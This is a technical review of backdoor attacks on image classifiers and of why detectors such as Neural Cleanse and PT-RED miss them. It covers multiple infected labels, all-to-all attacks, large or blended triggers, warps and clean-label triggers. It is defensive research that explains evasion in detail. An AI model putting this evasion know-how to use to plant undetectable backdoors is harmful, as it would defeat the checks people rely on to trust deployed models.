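An attacker can also give one label several triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same traffic sign, each a white square in a different position. One run of inversion and repair removed only one of them, and it took three runs to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. A defender who repairs the model without a detection result has no obvious way to know when to stop.

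### Low scores with only a few infected labels

Several later attacks also give separate triggers to separate labels, and their inventors report that Neural Cleanse misses them. Most of these attacks infect three to five labels, but the details mostly suggest that the low scores have a cause other than infected labels hiding one another.

Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, put invisible triggers in the red, green and blue channels of a picture. In their N-to-N attack, each channel's trigger leads to a different label. The average success rate was between 91% and 96% for every channel, on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes drawn from TinyImageNet, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1.3 percentage points. They also built an N-to-One version, in which the three triggers lead to a single label only when all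 are present.

| Network | Infected labels | Highest anomaly index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, N-to-N | 3 of 10 | 1.65 | Clean |
| CIFAR-10, N-to-One | 1 of 10 | 0.81 | Clean |
| TinyImageNet, N-to-N | 3 of 10 | Above 2 | Infected |
| TinyImageNet, N-to-One | 1 of 10 | 1.52 | Clean |
| Clean network | 0 | 1.32 | Clean |

Three infected labels out of ten was also the limit that Wang and colleagues found for MNIST, so masking alone could explain the three-label network's score of 1.65. Masking cannot explain the 0.81, because that network has one infected label and nine clean ones, the situation Neural Cleanse was designed for, and it still scored lower than the clean network. The most likely cause is the trigger, a faint change computed from the picture's own contents. Inversion looks for a fixed patch of colour and may find no small one with the same effect. If so, the same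 problem probably lowered the three-label network's score too.

In the TinyImageNet network with three infected labels, the scan did detect a backdoor. The infected labels were 0, 1 and 2, but the scan flagged 0, 2 and 7, so it missed label 1 and wrongly flagged label 7. Xue and colleagues still count this as a success for the attacker, who can keep using label 1. They add that the inverted triggers for labels 0 and 2 looked nothing like the real ones.

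The scan may have found those two labels by luck. Picking three of the ten labels at random would get at least two right about 18% of the time, and the mismatched triggers make luck more plausible. But an inverted trigger can be useful without looking like the original. The inverted triggers also looked wrong in Wang and colleagues' two Trojan Attack networks, yet using them to repair the networks cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 3.7% in one and from 97.6% to zero in the other. Those two backdoors were fragile, since training on clean pictures alone cut the rates to 10.91% and zero. Xue and colleagues did not try the repair on their own network, though it would have been a better test than comparing pictures of triggers.

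Hou and colleagues' M-to-N attack infects up to five labels and gives each one up to ten triggers, any one of which is enough to activate the backdoor. It hides a grey version of an ordinary picture from the infected class inside the input picture. With five infected labels, the success rate was at least 95% on all four datasets. The average anomaly index stayed below 2 throughout.

The number of infected labels is a poor explanation here too. On traffic signs, one of the four datasets, five labels are only 12% of the total, and fewer than the eight that Neural Cleanse could handle when the triggers were coloured squares. Hou and colleagues also list two attacks, Input-Aware and WaNet, as resistant to Neural Cleanse, although each infects only one label. Both attacks vary the change they make from picture to picture or spread it over the whole picture.

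An experiment by Hou and colleagues supports this reading. They took the exact change their attack made to one picture and added it to a different picture, which should have worked nearly as well if the backdoor responded to a fixed pattern. With four infected labels, the success rate fell from 99.70% to 15.30% on CIFAR-10 and from about 99% to 23.48% on traffic signs. The change that activates the backdoor therefore depends heavily on the picture, so inversion's search for a fixed pattern is misdirected. Some other fixed pattern might still work, but the low outlier scores suggest that inversion did not find a small one.

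An earlier attack, One-to-N, resembles the coloured squares more closely. It changes the pixels of one small square in the corner by different amounts, and the amount determines the label. Hou and colleagues rebuilt it because its code was not available, and tested it with four infected labels. It succeeded 99.61% of the time on MNIST but only 76.34% on traffic signs, where their own attack reached 99.89%. They list One-to-N, too, as resistant to Neural Cleanse. On ten-label datasets, four infected labels are 40% of the total, which is more than the scan could handle in Wang and colleagues' MNIST test. Masking is therefore a reasonable explanation for One-to-N's resistance, but not for that of the other attacks.

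Marksman, another attack in this family, lets the attacker choose any class as the output. It trains the triggers together with the classifier, so the attacker needs close control of the training process. Hou and colleagues consider this requirement and the triggers' poor transfer to other network architectures its main weaknesses.

### Does a network run out of room for backdoors?

Wang and colleagues expect a network to have a "maximum capacity" for learning backdoors, beyond which its ordinary performance would suffer. If that capacity were only a few backdoors, the limits of the scan would matter less, because no attacker could exceed them.

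Their own results give little support to the idea that limited capacity protects the scan. The MNIST, traffic-sign and PubFig networks could all hold a separate trigger for every label without any effect on accuracy. The traffic-sign network held 43 backdoors, and the scan fails on that network at nine. The YouTube Face network was the only one of the four where capacity did protect the scan. Its average attack success rate dropped clearly once more than 15.6% of the labels, or about 200 people, had a trigger. The scan could still handle 375 infected labels in that network, so an attacker who infected enough labels to defeat it would have had to accept weaker backdoors.

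Schneider and colleagues ran a much larger test with their universal backdoors, which infect every class of a network trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes in its standard version and thousands more in its full one. Each class gets its own black-and-white grid as its trigger, covering 3.8% of the picture, and similar classes get grids that share parts. For comparison, they also gave every class an unrelated random grid.

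| Classes | Doctored pictures | Share of training set | Doctored pictures per class | Success, related triggers | Success, unrelated triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.16% | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.39% | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.62% | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 0.40% | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 0.22% | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
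| 6,000 | 12,000 | 0.15% | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

The backdoors did not reduce the 1,000-class networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures. A clean network scored 68.49%, and the infected ones scored between 68.9% and 69.4%.

The 99.98% figure matters most for the capacity argument. Those triggers have nothing in common, so the network had to learn 2,000 separate associations, and it learned nearly all of them. Two thousand is ten times the number at which the YouTube Face network's performance began to drop.

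The experiment cannot establish that the fall to 47.31% at 6,000 classes reflects a limit on the network's capacity. Schneider and colleagues kept the number of doctored pictures at 12,000 while the number of classes tripled, so each class had fewer doctored examples. The first and last rows both have two doctored pictures per class and nearly the same overall share, and success is still much lower with 6,000 classes. However, the 6,000-class network also had a different design and a shorter training run. The trigger grids are another possible cause because they have only 30 cells. Schneider and colleagues blame this for the failure to reach 100% even with 1,000 classes, since some classes end up with grids that are too similar to tell apart. With six times as many classes, more grids would be too similar, so the limit could lie in the set of triggers rather than in the network.

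The unrelated triggers, by contrast, either work almost perfectly or hardly at all. In the table, they fail with five doctored pictures per class and work with six, whatever the number of classes. The network learns them late, after about 70 passes through the data, when it has begun to memorise its training set. Stopping training early would therefore keep the network from learning them.

Related triggers make each other more effective. Schneider and colleagues put one poisoned image into each of 100 classes and varied the number in the other 900. As that number grew, the attack success rate for the 100 classes rose from almost zero to over 70%, even though each still had only one poisoned image. When they heavily poisoned only another 100 classes instead of 900, the rate still reached 67.72%. If a model had a fixed capacity for backdoors, we would expect each new one to weaken those already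 there.

The face recogniser was a small network, with only 160 neurons in its second-to-last layer, against 512 in the ResNet-18 that learned 1,000 ImageNet triggers. When Wang and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor from the face recogniser by deleting neurons in that layer, accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%, which they attributed to the same neurons serving both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. A shortage of neurons is a plausible cause of the drop beyond 200 labels, but the images were also small, at 55 by 47 pixels, and more than a thousand distinct colour patterns may have been hard to tell apart. The limit on how many triggers a network can learn appears to be specific to particular small networks, so a defender with a large modern one should not count on it.

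### Neural Cleanse against networks with every class infected

Schneider and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse as a way to repair their 1,000-class networks. Its outlier step picked the most suspicious trigger, and they used that trigger to retrain the network, then measured how much of the attack remained. The defender had 1% of the clean training data, about 12,800 images, and had to stop if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. They also put the same networks through ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on clean images without an inverted trigger.

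| Network | Success before | After Neural Cleanse | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related triggers, 2,000 doctored pictures | 80.1% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Related triggers, 5,000 | 95.5% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Related triggers, 8,000 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Unrelated triggers, 8,000 | 100% | 98.0% | 99.5% |

For the related triggers, the two columns on the right are nearly the same, so the inverted trigger contributed almost nothing. This is expected, because completely removing one backdoor out of 1,000 lowers the average success rate by 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the change must come from retraining in general.

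The result is a fair criticism of repairing one label at a time, but it does not contradict the 2.83% that Wang and colleagues obtained by repairing every label, which Schneider and colleagues did not try. Doing so would require 1,000 full inversions, with only about 13 clean pictures per class instead of the roughly 80 in the traffic-sign experiment. It is not known whether the repair would work at that scale.

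Schneider and colleagues report no anomaly index, so we can't tell from these figures how the network would have scored if scanned. An index would also be easy to misread, because when every label has a backdoor, the scan compares infected labels only with each other. Under the normal model, about 23 of 1,000 labels would fall below the cut by chance. Every label the scan flagged would be infected, but it would flag about as many in a clean network of the same size. A high detection rate against a universal backdoor therefore means very little unless the same study also scans clean networks.

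A successor, *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), makes the triggers invisible. It trains a second network to produce a faint pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with similar classes again receiving related patterns. The attack succeeded 72.0% of the time with two doctored pictures per class and 93.8% with eight, compared with 0.4% and 92.9% for the visible full-picture triggers of Schneider and colleagues. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not change.

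Lin and colleagues tried three repair methods and five detectors on these networks, but not Neural Cleanse, so their results don't show how the attack affects trigger size or the anomaly index. Two of the detectors, BARBIE and MM-BD, judge the network as a whole, while the other three look for triggered pictures. BARBIE counts violations of what is expected of a clean network and had a limit of five; the infected networks had two, three and four. MM-BD uses a margin between the network's outputs instead of a trigger size and flags a network as infected if its p-value is below 0.05. All three networks passed, with p-values of 0.075, 0.120 and 0.129. The first is close enough to the 0.05 cutoff that testing a few more networks at the same poisoning rate could have changed the result.

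## All-to-all attacks, where each class is sent to a different label

In an all-to-all attack, an attacker can infect every label with one trigger that sends each class to its own assigned label. Gu and colleagues built a digit classifier in which the trigger raises each digit by one, so a triggered 3 is read as 4. The network gave the intended wrong label to all but 0.56% of triggered images. Its error on ordinary images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the clean network's 0.50%.

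A class pair is an ordered pair of a source class and the label its triggered pictures are sent to, such as 3 and 4. Gu and colleagues also tried all 90 single-pair attacks on the ten digits. The least successful, from 1 to 5, failed on only 0.09% of triggered pictures.

Moving each class to the next label is only one possible assignment. In *UMD*, a paper on detecting such attacks, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) match classes to labels at random, and in some networks they infect only two, five or eight of the ten classes. Each source class can have only one assigned label, because a single trigger cannot make the network give the same picture two labels. A network with $K$ classes therefore has at most $K$ infected pairs of source class and assigned label.

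These backdoors are harder to plant than all-to-one backdoors. A network with an all-to-one backdoor can ignore everything in the picture except the trigger, but here the target label depends on the true class, so the network has to recognise that too. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Xiang, Xiong and Li, a small pasted patch succeeded 99.7% of the time when every class went to one label and 91.4% of the time when target labels were assigned at random. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was about 93% in both cases. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified categories of ImageNet photographs, the patch mostly failed when they tried to infect eight or all ten classes.

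### What label-by-label inversion recovers

In the digit classifier whose backdoor shifts every digit up by one, the trigger sends 3s to label 4, 0s to label 1, and 7s to label 8. Only one of the nine other classes is sent to label 4, which is 11% of the images from those nine classes if all classes are equally common. With 43 classes, the figure is 1 in 42, or 2.4%.

The planted trigger falls 88 percentage points short of the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires, so the optimiser has to find a pattern that moves the other eight classes by overriding their features, much as it would in a clean network. Including the planted trigger might make this harder, since it pushes those eight classes towards other labels. The size of the recovered pattern is therefore weak evidence of whether there is a backdoor.

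The planted trigger's size no longer sets an upper limit on the inverted trigger for a whole label. The limit holds only for a single pair: if the trigger $T$ sends class $s$ to label $t$, then

$$\delta_{s \to t} \le |T|$$

where $\delta_{s \to t}$ is the smallest change that sends pictures of class $s$ to $t$. Partial backdoors, which work on only some source classes, have the same effect. The table assumes ten equally common classes and a trigger that always works on its chosen classes and never on others.

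| Attack | Infected labels | Infected pairs | Share of other-class pictures the trigger brings to an infected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 1 | 9 | 100% |
| All-to-one, but sparing one class | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Single pair | 1 | 1 | 11% |
| Five classes, each to its own label | 5 | 5 | 11% |
| All-to-all | 10 | 10 | 11% |

A planted trigger that spares even one class misses the 99% requirement, although the optimiser could probably still start from that trigger and enlarge it to move the remaining class. Triggers in the single-pair and all-to-all cases fall much further short, and would miss even a 50% requirement. A requirement below 11% would create a new problem, because the optimiser could then meet it for a clean label by converting only the easiest class.

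An all-to-all attack infects every label, so the outlier test has no clean labels for comparison. A better outlier test would not be enough to fix detection because, unlike attacks with separate triggers, an all-to-all attack gives no reason to expect small inverted triggers for the infected labels. In tests by Xiang, Xiong and Li, Neural Cleanse flagged 30% of the all-to-all CIFAR-10 networks and 40% of the clean ones.

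### The same trigger with one source class or nine

The best evidence that the number of source classes matters comes from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019). They trained groups of 25 CIFAR-10 networks with a faint chessboard pattern as the trigger. In one group the trigger worked on all nine other classes, and in another the attacker targeted only pictures of cars. Neural Cleanse, with its requirement loosened to 80%, named the right label in all 25 networks of the first group but only 4 of the second. When the trigger was four pixels and planted only for cars, it named the right label in 9 of 25.

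Masking cannot explain the difference, because each of these networks has one infected label out of ten. The chessboard pattern cannot explain it either, since Neural Cleanse worked well on that pattern when all nine classes were involved. The optimiser never reached 80% for some labels, which Xiang, Miller and Kesidis dropped to avoid distorting the median. Changing the cutoff would not have helped much, because the highest anomaly indices in the single-source chessboard networks overlapped with those in clean networks, and Neural Cleanse had already flagged 4 of the 25 clean networks at the usual cutoff of 2.

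The method may have found some of the single-source backdoors partly because their triggers were less selective than the attacker intended. When Xiang, Miller and Kesidis put the trigger on pictures from classes the attacker had not chosen, the classifier also gave many of those pictures the infected label. They call this collateral damage. It means that the planted trigger moves more than 11% of pictures, sometimes far more, which makes the inverted trigger smaller. An all-to-all backdoor has less room for this leakage because every class already has its own assigned label.

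Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison on traffic signs in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*. Three of their four triggers are patterns that an optimiser keeps small in total energy ($L_2$), number of changed pixels ($L_0$) or largest single change ($L_\infty$). The fourth uses steganography to hide a text string in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values. The first two columns of results list the labels that Neural Cleanse flagged.

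| Trigger | All source classes, true label 28 | Source class 4 only, true label 7 | Highest anomaly index when all 43 labels have their own trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 28 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.80 |
| $L_0$ | 0, 28 | 0, 1 | 1.22 |
| $L_\infty$ | 11, 28 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.57 |
| Hidden text | No test | 0, 1, 2 | 1.37 |

With all source classes, the scan found the right label every time, along with a false one in two of the three networks. With one source class, it never found label 7, although the backdoors succeeded on 94% to 97% of triggered pictures. The scan correctly flagged these networks as infected but identified the wrong labels. A defender who repaired only labels 0, 1 and 2 would probably have left the backdoor in place.

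Four different triggers led to nearly the same wrong answer, which suggests that labels 0, 1 and 2 are easy to reach in this kind of network. Li and colleagues list no scan of a clean network, which would check this. They also list no all-source comparison for the hidden-text trigger. That trigger's effect on a pixel depends on the pixel's original value, and a fixed pattern cannot reproduce the effect exactly, so the type of trigger may partly explain the miss.

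The last column probably shows a failure of scoring instead, because each label's trigger works on every source class and inversion should be able to find it. This is an inference from how the attack works, since Li and colleagues give no trigger sizes for these networks. A defender might catch these networks with a fixed limit on trigger size, but the limit would not help if inversion had returned the wrong sizes.

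### Inverting a trigger for every class pair

Wang and colleagues anticipated partial backdoors and proposed that the defender invert a trigger for every ordered pair of classes, using only pictures from the source class, and apply the same outlier test to the triggers' sizes. The planted trigger is then a possible solution again, because it only has to move the class it was trained to move.

This also restores a clean majority. An all-to-all attack infects 10 of 90 pairs with ten classes and 43 of 1,806 with 43 classes. With $K$ classes, the infected share is 1 in $K - 1$, so it shrinks as $K$ grows. Under the earlier normal model, an infected pair needs a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations with ten classes and 2.1 with 43, close to the minimum of 2.

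However, the 99% requirement must be lower. A planted trigger that succeeds on about 91% of its intended images, as in the all-to-all CIFAR-10 networks, fails a 99% test even on the correct pair of classes. Xiang, Xiong and Li use 90% in their pairwise inversion and advise against setting the threshold too high.

There is little evidence for the original proposal. Wang and colleagues infected just one of the 90 label pairs in an MNIST digit classifier, which is the easiest case for an outlier test. They reported that the modified detection and repair both worked, but they gave no anomaly index or success rate and left a detailed evaluation to future work.

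They expected the pairwise scan to need $K$ times as much computation as the original and suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the factor to $\log K$. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis give a lower estimate. Each pairwise run uses pictures from one class instead of $K - 1$ classes, so if every run takes the same number of steps, the two scans process the same total number of pictures. On the single-source networks with the four-pixel trigger, their pairwise scan averaged 698 seconds and Neural Cleanse averaged 912, since moving one class usually takes fewer steps than moving nine.

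That saving depends on runs taking less time when they use fewer pictures. The YouTube Face network has about 1.6 million pairs. If each pair took the 14.6 seconds that Neural Cleanse needed per label, a pairwise scan would take about nine months.

### Clean pairs that need only a small trigger

A natural backdoor is a small pattern that changes a clean network's output although nobody planted it. Natural backdoors are a bigger problem for pairs than for labels. A pattern that turns every class into trucks must also turn cars into trucks, so (leaving aside the few per cent of pictures that may fail) the trigger for a pair can never need to be larger than the trigger for its label:

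$$\delta_{s \to t} \le \delta_{\forall \to t}$$

The trigger size for a whole label depends heavily on the classes that are hardest to convert. Examining each pair of classes separately reveals the easy ones, some of which may need triggers as small as a planted one. Xiang, Xiong and Li give this as the reason that pair sizes alone cause false alarms. When they applied a MAD test to only those sizes, it flagged every clean CIFAR-10 network they tried.

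The number of tests makes this worse. If pair sizes were independent and normally distributed, a cutoff of 2 would raise a false alarm in about 87% of clean ten-class networks. In a clean network with 43 classes, about 41 pairs would fall beyond the cutoff by chance, almost as many as an all-to-all attack infects. These figures are rough because pairs that share a class are surely not independent. Even so, a defender could conclude little from a list of 40 suspicious pairs.

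Some easy pairs can be identified in advance because the network already confuses the two classes. If it mislabels some cars as trucks without any trigger, the optimiser needs a smaller change to reach its target. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis correct for this by fitting a curve to the share of pictures moved at each size of change during the run. They extend the curve back to zero to estimate the size of change equivalent to the existing confusion, and add that amount to the pair's size. The correction can't help with two classes that look alike but are rarely confused by the network. The researchers acknowledge that such a pair may need as small a change as a real backdoor and leave the problem open.

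### PT-RED

PT-RED, the detector that Xiang, Miller and Kesidis built around pairwise inversion, differs from Neural Cleanse in both its inversion and its scoring.

For each pair, the optimiser searches for one change $v_{st}$ to add to the pixel values of every clean picture from class $s$. It starts from zero and adjusts $v_{st}$ to make label $t$ more likely, stopping when the classifier labels 80% of the pictures as $t$. The method uses no mask and measures the size of the change by its $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, so a faint pattern across the whole picture can count as small.

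PT-RED then takes the reciprocal of each size,

$$r_{st} = \frac{1}{\lVert v_{st} \rVert_2}$$

which turns unusually small triggers into unusually large values. It needs a null distribution, meaning the distribution these values would have for clean pairs. The detector assumes that an attack has only one infected label, so at most $K - 1$ pairs can be infected. It sets aside the $K - 1$ largest values and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the other $(K - 1)^2$. With ten classes, it sets aside 9 values and uses 81.

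Some of the values it sets aside may be clean, and simply deleting them would make the clean distribution look narrower than it is. PT-RED therefore fits the curve on the condition that the values it uses lie below the smallest one it set aside. This leaves room for clean values above that point. If $G$ is the fitted cumulative distribution and $r_{\max}$ the largest of all the values, the chance that a clean network would produce a value at least that large is

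$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

The scan flags the network if $p$ is below 0.05. The exponent corrects for the number of pairs tested. With 90 pairs, the largest value must be so large that only about 1 clean pair in 1,750 would exceed it.

The following results show how much setting the suspects aside affects detection. A detection counts only if the scan correctly identifies an infected pair, including its source class.

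| Networks, 25 in each group | PT-RED | Same test, curve fitted to all 90 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, one source class | 92% detected | 48% detected |
| Chessboard trigger, one source class | 92% detected | 44% detected |
| Chessboard trigger, nine source classes | 100% detected | 52% detected |
| Clean | 100% passed | 100% passed |

Masking also causes the drop in the second column, this time among pairs of classes. It occurs even when the attacker planted only one pair. Collateral damage is a likely reason, since it gives several other pairs small triggers too. Collateral damage also explains some of PT-RED's own misses. In the single-source chessboard group, every scan found the right label, but 8% were counted as failures because they identified a source class the attacker hadn't chosen.

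An all-to-all attack breaks the assumption of one infected label, but it produces $K$ infected pairs, only one more than the $K - 1$ that PT-RED sets aside. Suppose 80 clean pairs have values averaging 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and ten infected pairs have values of 12. A gamma curve fitted to all 90 values stretches so far to cover the infected pairs that $p$ is about 0.32, and the network passes as clean. If the fit leaves out the nine largest values, one infected pair remains among the 81, and $p$ is practically zero.

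The ratio of 12 is realistic for a favourable case. In one experiment by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, the inverted triggers averaged 0.10 for the infected pair and 1.24 for pairs without a backdoor. So PT-RED's assumption of one infected label may not be the main reason for its poor results on all-to-all networks. Xiang, Xiong and Li, however, say that PT-RED cannot handle more than one infected label. In their tests, it flagged 45% of the all-to-all networks trained on CIFAR-10. Natural backdoors are another possible reason for the poor results. If there are enough of them, some stay in the baseline and stretch the fitted curve as infected pairs do.

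PT-RED's basic version looks for a change added to the picture, and it misses triggers that replace part of the picture with a patch. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis found that a variant that adds the change to an early layer's output can detect these too. On the original four groups, this variant detected 88%, 100% and 100% of the infected networks and again flagged none of the clean ones.

*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019), by the same three researchers, uses a different statistic for triggers that are visible objects, such as a pair of glasses on a face. It measures how well a pattern confined to a fixed area works, instead of how large a pattern must be to reach a fixed success rate. For each class pair, an optimiser tries square regions of several widths and finds the pattern in each that moves the largest share of the source class to the target label. The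 detector averages these shares across the widths and looks for pairs with unusually high averages, so the planted trigger does not have to be smaller than the patterns that clean pairs require.

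## Large triggers and other ways the size gap closes

Infecting a single label hardly changes the median or the MAD, so masking does not hide that label. The label can still pass the test if its inverted trigger is not much smaller than the clean labels' triggers. An attacker can close this size gap by enlarging the planted trigger, but several later attacks do so with triggers that are small or barely visible.

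### How large the trigger has to be

In the ten-label example with one infected label, the rule flags only triggers smaller than 50.4. An infected label with a trigger of size 51 would score 1.97 and go unflagged, although the smallest clean trigger has size 70. An infected label can therefore have the smallest trigger by a clear margin and still be missed.

If the clean sizes follow a normal distribution, the cutoff lies two standard deviations below their mean. An infected label then escapes detection once its trigger reaches 60% of the average clean size if the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, or 40% if the standard deviation is 30%.

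Larger triggers also make extra backdoors harder to detect. With three infected labels in the ten-label example, the cutoff falls to 35.6, so the scan would miss triggers of size 40, 41 and 42. It would flag any one of them if no other label were infected.

Wang and colleagues measured how large a trigger the scan could detect on traffic signs by enlarging their white square from 4×4 pixels (1.6% of the picture) to 16×16 (25%). The inverted trigger grew along with the planted one. Beyond 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the picture, the infected label's inverted trigger was similar in size to those of the clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The trigger's pattern mattered less than its size. The scan still detected small squares filled with random colours in all four kinds of network, and it detected triangles and chessboards on traffic signs.

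They also give limits for two other networks:

| Network | Labels | Picture size in pixels | Largest trigger detected | Approximate number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28×28 | 18% of the picture | 140 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 32×32 | 19% | 196 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 55×47 | 39% | 1,010 |

Wang and colleagues attribute these limits to the size of the clean labels' triggers, which they expect to grow with the number of labels. This is plausible, because a pattern for one label has to move pictures of every other class into that label, and more classes usually mean more features to override. But three networks are weak evidence. Going from 10 labels to 43 raised the limit by only one percentage point, and the face recogniser differs from the other two networks in much more than its number of labels.

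The cutoff depends on both the clean sizes and their spread, and a wide spread lowers it. A defender can calculate the cutoff for any network after scanning it, and a pass means more when the cutoff is high. If the rule flags only triggers smaller than 6 pixels, a pass is very weak evidence that the network has no backdoor.

### A large planted trigger can have a small inverse

These limits apply to the size of the planted trigger, which is only an upper bound on the size of the inverted one. In the original six networks, the three smallest white squares kept at least 75% of their size after inversion, but PubFig's larger square shrank from 576 to 171 and the Trojan Square shrank from 3,481 to 311.

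The inverted triggers were smaller but worked just as well, all succeeding more than 97.5% of the time in these networks, against more than 97.0% for the planted ones. Wang and colleagues say they were smaller because the network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and because the penalty on size removes any pixels the network does not need. Ordinary backdoor training does little to make the network depend on every pixel. The doctored pictures always contain the whole trigger, so a network that responds to only one corner of it fits the training set equally well.

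Enlarging a trigger therefore helps the attacker only if the network learns to depend on most of the added area. The traffic-sign network evidently depended on enough of its 16×16 square to defeat the scan. The PubFig network depended on less than a third of its square, which covered about 1% of the picture. PubFig's pictures have far more pixels, which may make neighbouring pixels of a white square more redundant, but nobody has tested this on otherwise similar networks. Without such a test, the 18%, 19% and 39% figures can't safely be treated as general limits, even for white squares.

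### Triggers spread over the whole picture

A large square trigger is easy to see. Wang and colleagues noted that an attacker might find ways to enlarge a trigger while keeping it inconspicuous. Blending is one way to do this. A blended trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the whole of the first, so its mask has the same small value everywhere. On a 32×32 picture, a 10% blend has size 102, about the same as a solid 10×10 square. A 20% blend has size 205, slightly more than the 14×14 square that marked the limit for traffic signs.

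In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that blended triggers rarely escape Neural Cleanse, although they often should if only the size of the planted trigger mattered. The team tested CIFAR-10 networks of three designs, with 20 networks for each combination of design and attack.

| Trigger | ResNet18 flagged | VGG16 flagged | DenseNet121 flagged | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
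| Small patch (BadNets) | 20 | 18 | 18 | 56 |
| Blended picture | 20 | 19 | 20 | 59 |
| Slight warp of the whole picture (WaNet) | 11 | 10 | 13 | 34 |
| Different pattern for each picture (Input-Aware) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer colour levels (Bpp) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An image-wide trigger is protected more by being impossible to express as a mask and a pattern than by being large. The blended trigger covers every pixel, but the scan caught it as reliably as a small patch because it is a fixed pattern. Inversion can start from that pattern and discard whatever isn't needed to trigger the backdoor. A warp shifts the image's own pixels, so the change at each point depends on what was there before. No single mask and pattern can reproduce that, so the size of the planted warp sets no upper limit on the size of the inverted trigger. The scan still caught about half of the warped networks, presumably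 because they also responded to some fixed pattern.

Neural Cleanse did much worse in other tests of the same three attacks. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) used patch, blended and warped triggers on four datasets and four network designs, and Neural Cleanse ranked the right label first in 35.1% of cases. If it had missed only the warped triggers, it would have scored near 67%, so the warps cannot be the whole explanation. Both studies include a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged 51 of the 60 such networks infected with these attacks, but in Arazzi and Nocera's it named the right label in only one in six. Naming the label is harder than flagging the network, but a difference this large suggests that the result also depends heavily on how each group trained its networks and ran the inversion.

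Some detectors measure size in feature space instead. Features are the numbers a network computes from a picture in its later layers, just before it chooses a label. A warp that changes every pixel may affect the label through only a few features. Xu and colleagues fitted a mask over 8,192 feature values, with a penalty on its size, so that the values inside the mask were enough to produce the correct label and those outside led to a wrong one.

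In the warped network the mask kept 7,401, leaving about 790 outside. Those 790 gave a classification loss of 2.34, close to the 2.30 of an even guess among ten labels. In the patch and blended networks the masks kept only 2,259 and 2,085, and the many features left outside still gave mostly correct labels, with losses of 0.26 and 0.20. The mask had therefore not isolated the backdoor in either. (A loss near that of guessing could also mean that the features left outside the warped network's mask carry little information of any kind, so it is weak proof that they contain the backdoor.)

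Measuring size this way can make simple triggers hard to detect. BTI-DBF, a feature-space detector whose mask had no size penalty, flagged all 20 ResNet18 networks with the colour-level trigger, but only 5 of 20 with a patch and none of 20 with a blended picture. Without the penalty, the mask tended to fill up with ones, much as pixel inversion without one would cover the whole picture. Adding the penalty raised detection to 18 of 20 for the patch and all 20 for the blended picture. A network also has only one mask of this kind, so there are no per-label sizes to compare with a MAD test.

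When pixel inversion fails on an infected label and returns a large, diffuse mask, Arazzi and Nocera take the mask as a sign that the trigger covers the whole image, and they choose a different repair. This works only if the defender already knows which label is infected, because a clean label should also produce a large mask.

### When clean labels have small triggers too

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds a pattern only to training pictures that already belong to the target class, so every altered picture keeps its correct label. One such attack, Narcissus, spreads a faint trigger over the whole picture. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the CIFAR-10 networks that Arazzi and Nocera scanned. Narcissus closes the size gap by changing the trigger, independently of the 99% requirement.

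In two of these networks, trigger inversion found a compact trigger for all ten labels, each covering roughly 30 to 50 of the 1,024 pixels and working on about 96% of pictures. The infected label's trigger was the sixth smallest in the ResNet-18 network and the ninth smallest in the VGG-19 network. Its outlier score was zero or below in both, meaning the trigger was no smaller than the median.

In the Narcissus networks, the size gap closes because the clean labels have small triggers. When the labels are ranked by trigger size, the infected label falls in the middle or near the large end, so no rule that selects for small sizes can identify it. A better cutoff could have helped in the traffic-sign networks with 13 separate backdoors, but it would not help in these networks.

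The paper contradicts itself about the size of these masks. Its main text calls them large and diffuse, but its appendix puts them at 30 to 50 pixels. The ranks are unhelpful either way, but if the main text is right, the clean labels behaved normally and the infected label's trigger was as large as theirs.

Treating every label as infected, which Wang and colleagues suggest for a cautious defender, also worked poorly. When Arazzi and Nocera gave their repair method the infected label, it cut the attack success rate to 1.1% in the ResNet-18 network and 15.3% in the VGG-19 network, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points. When they repaired all ten labels, the ResNet-18 network lost 22 points of accuracy. The VGG-19 network lost 13 points, and the attack still succeeded every time. Their method adjusts only a small set of added weights, so training the whole network might work better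 for ten repairs at once.

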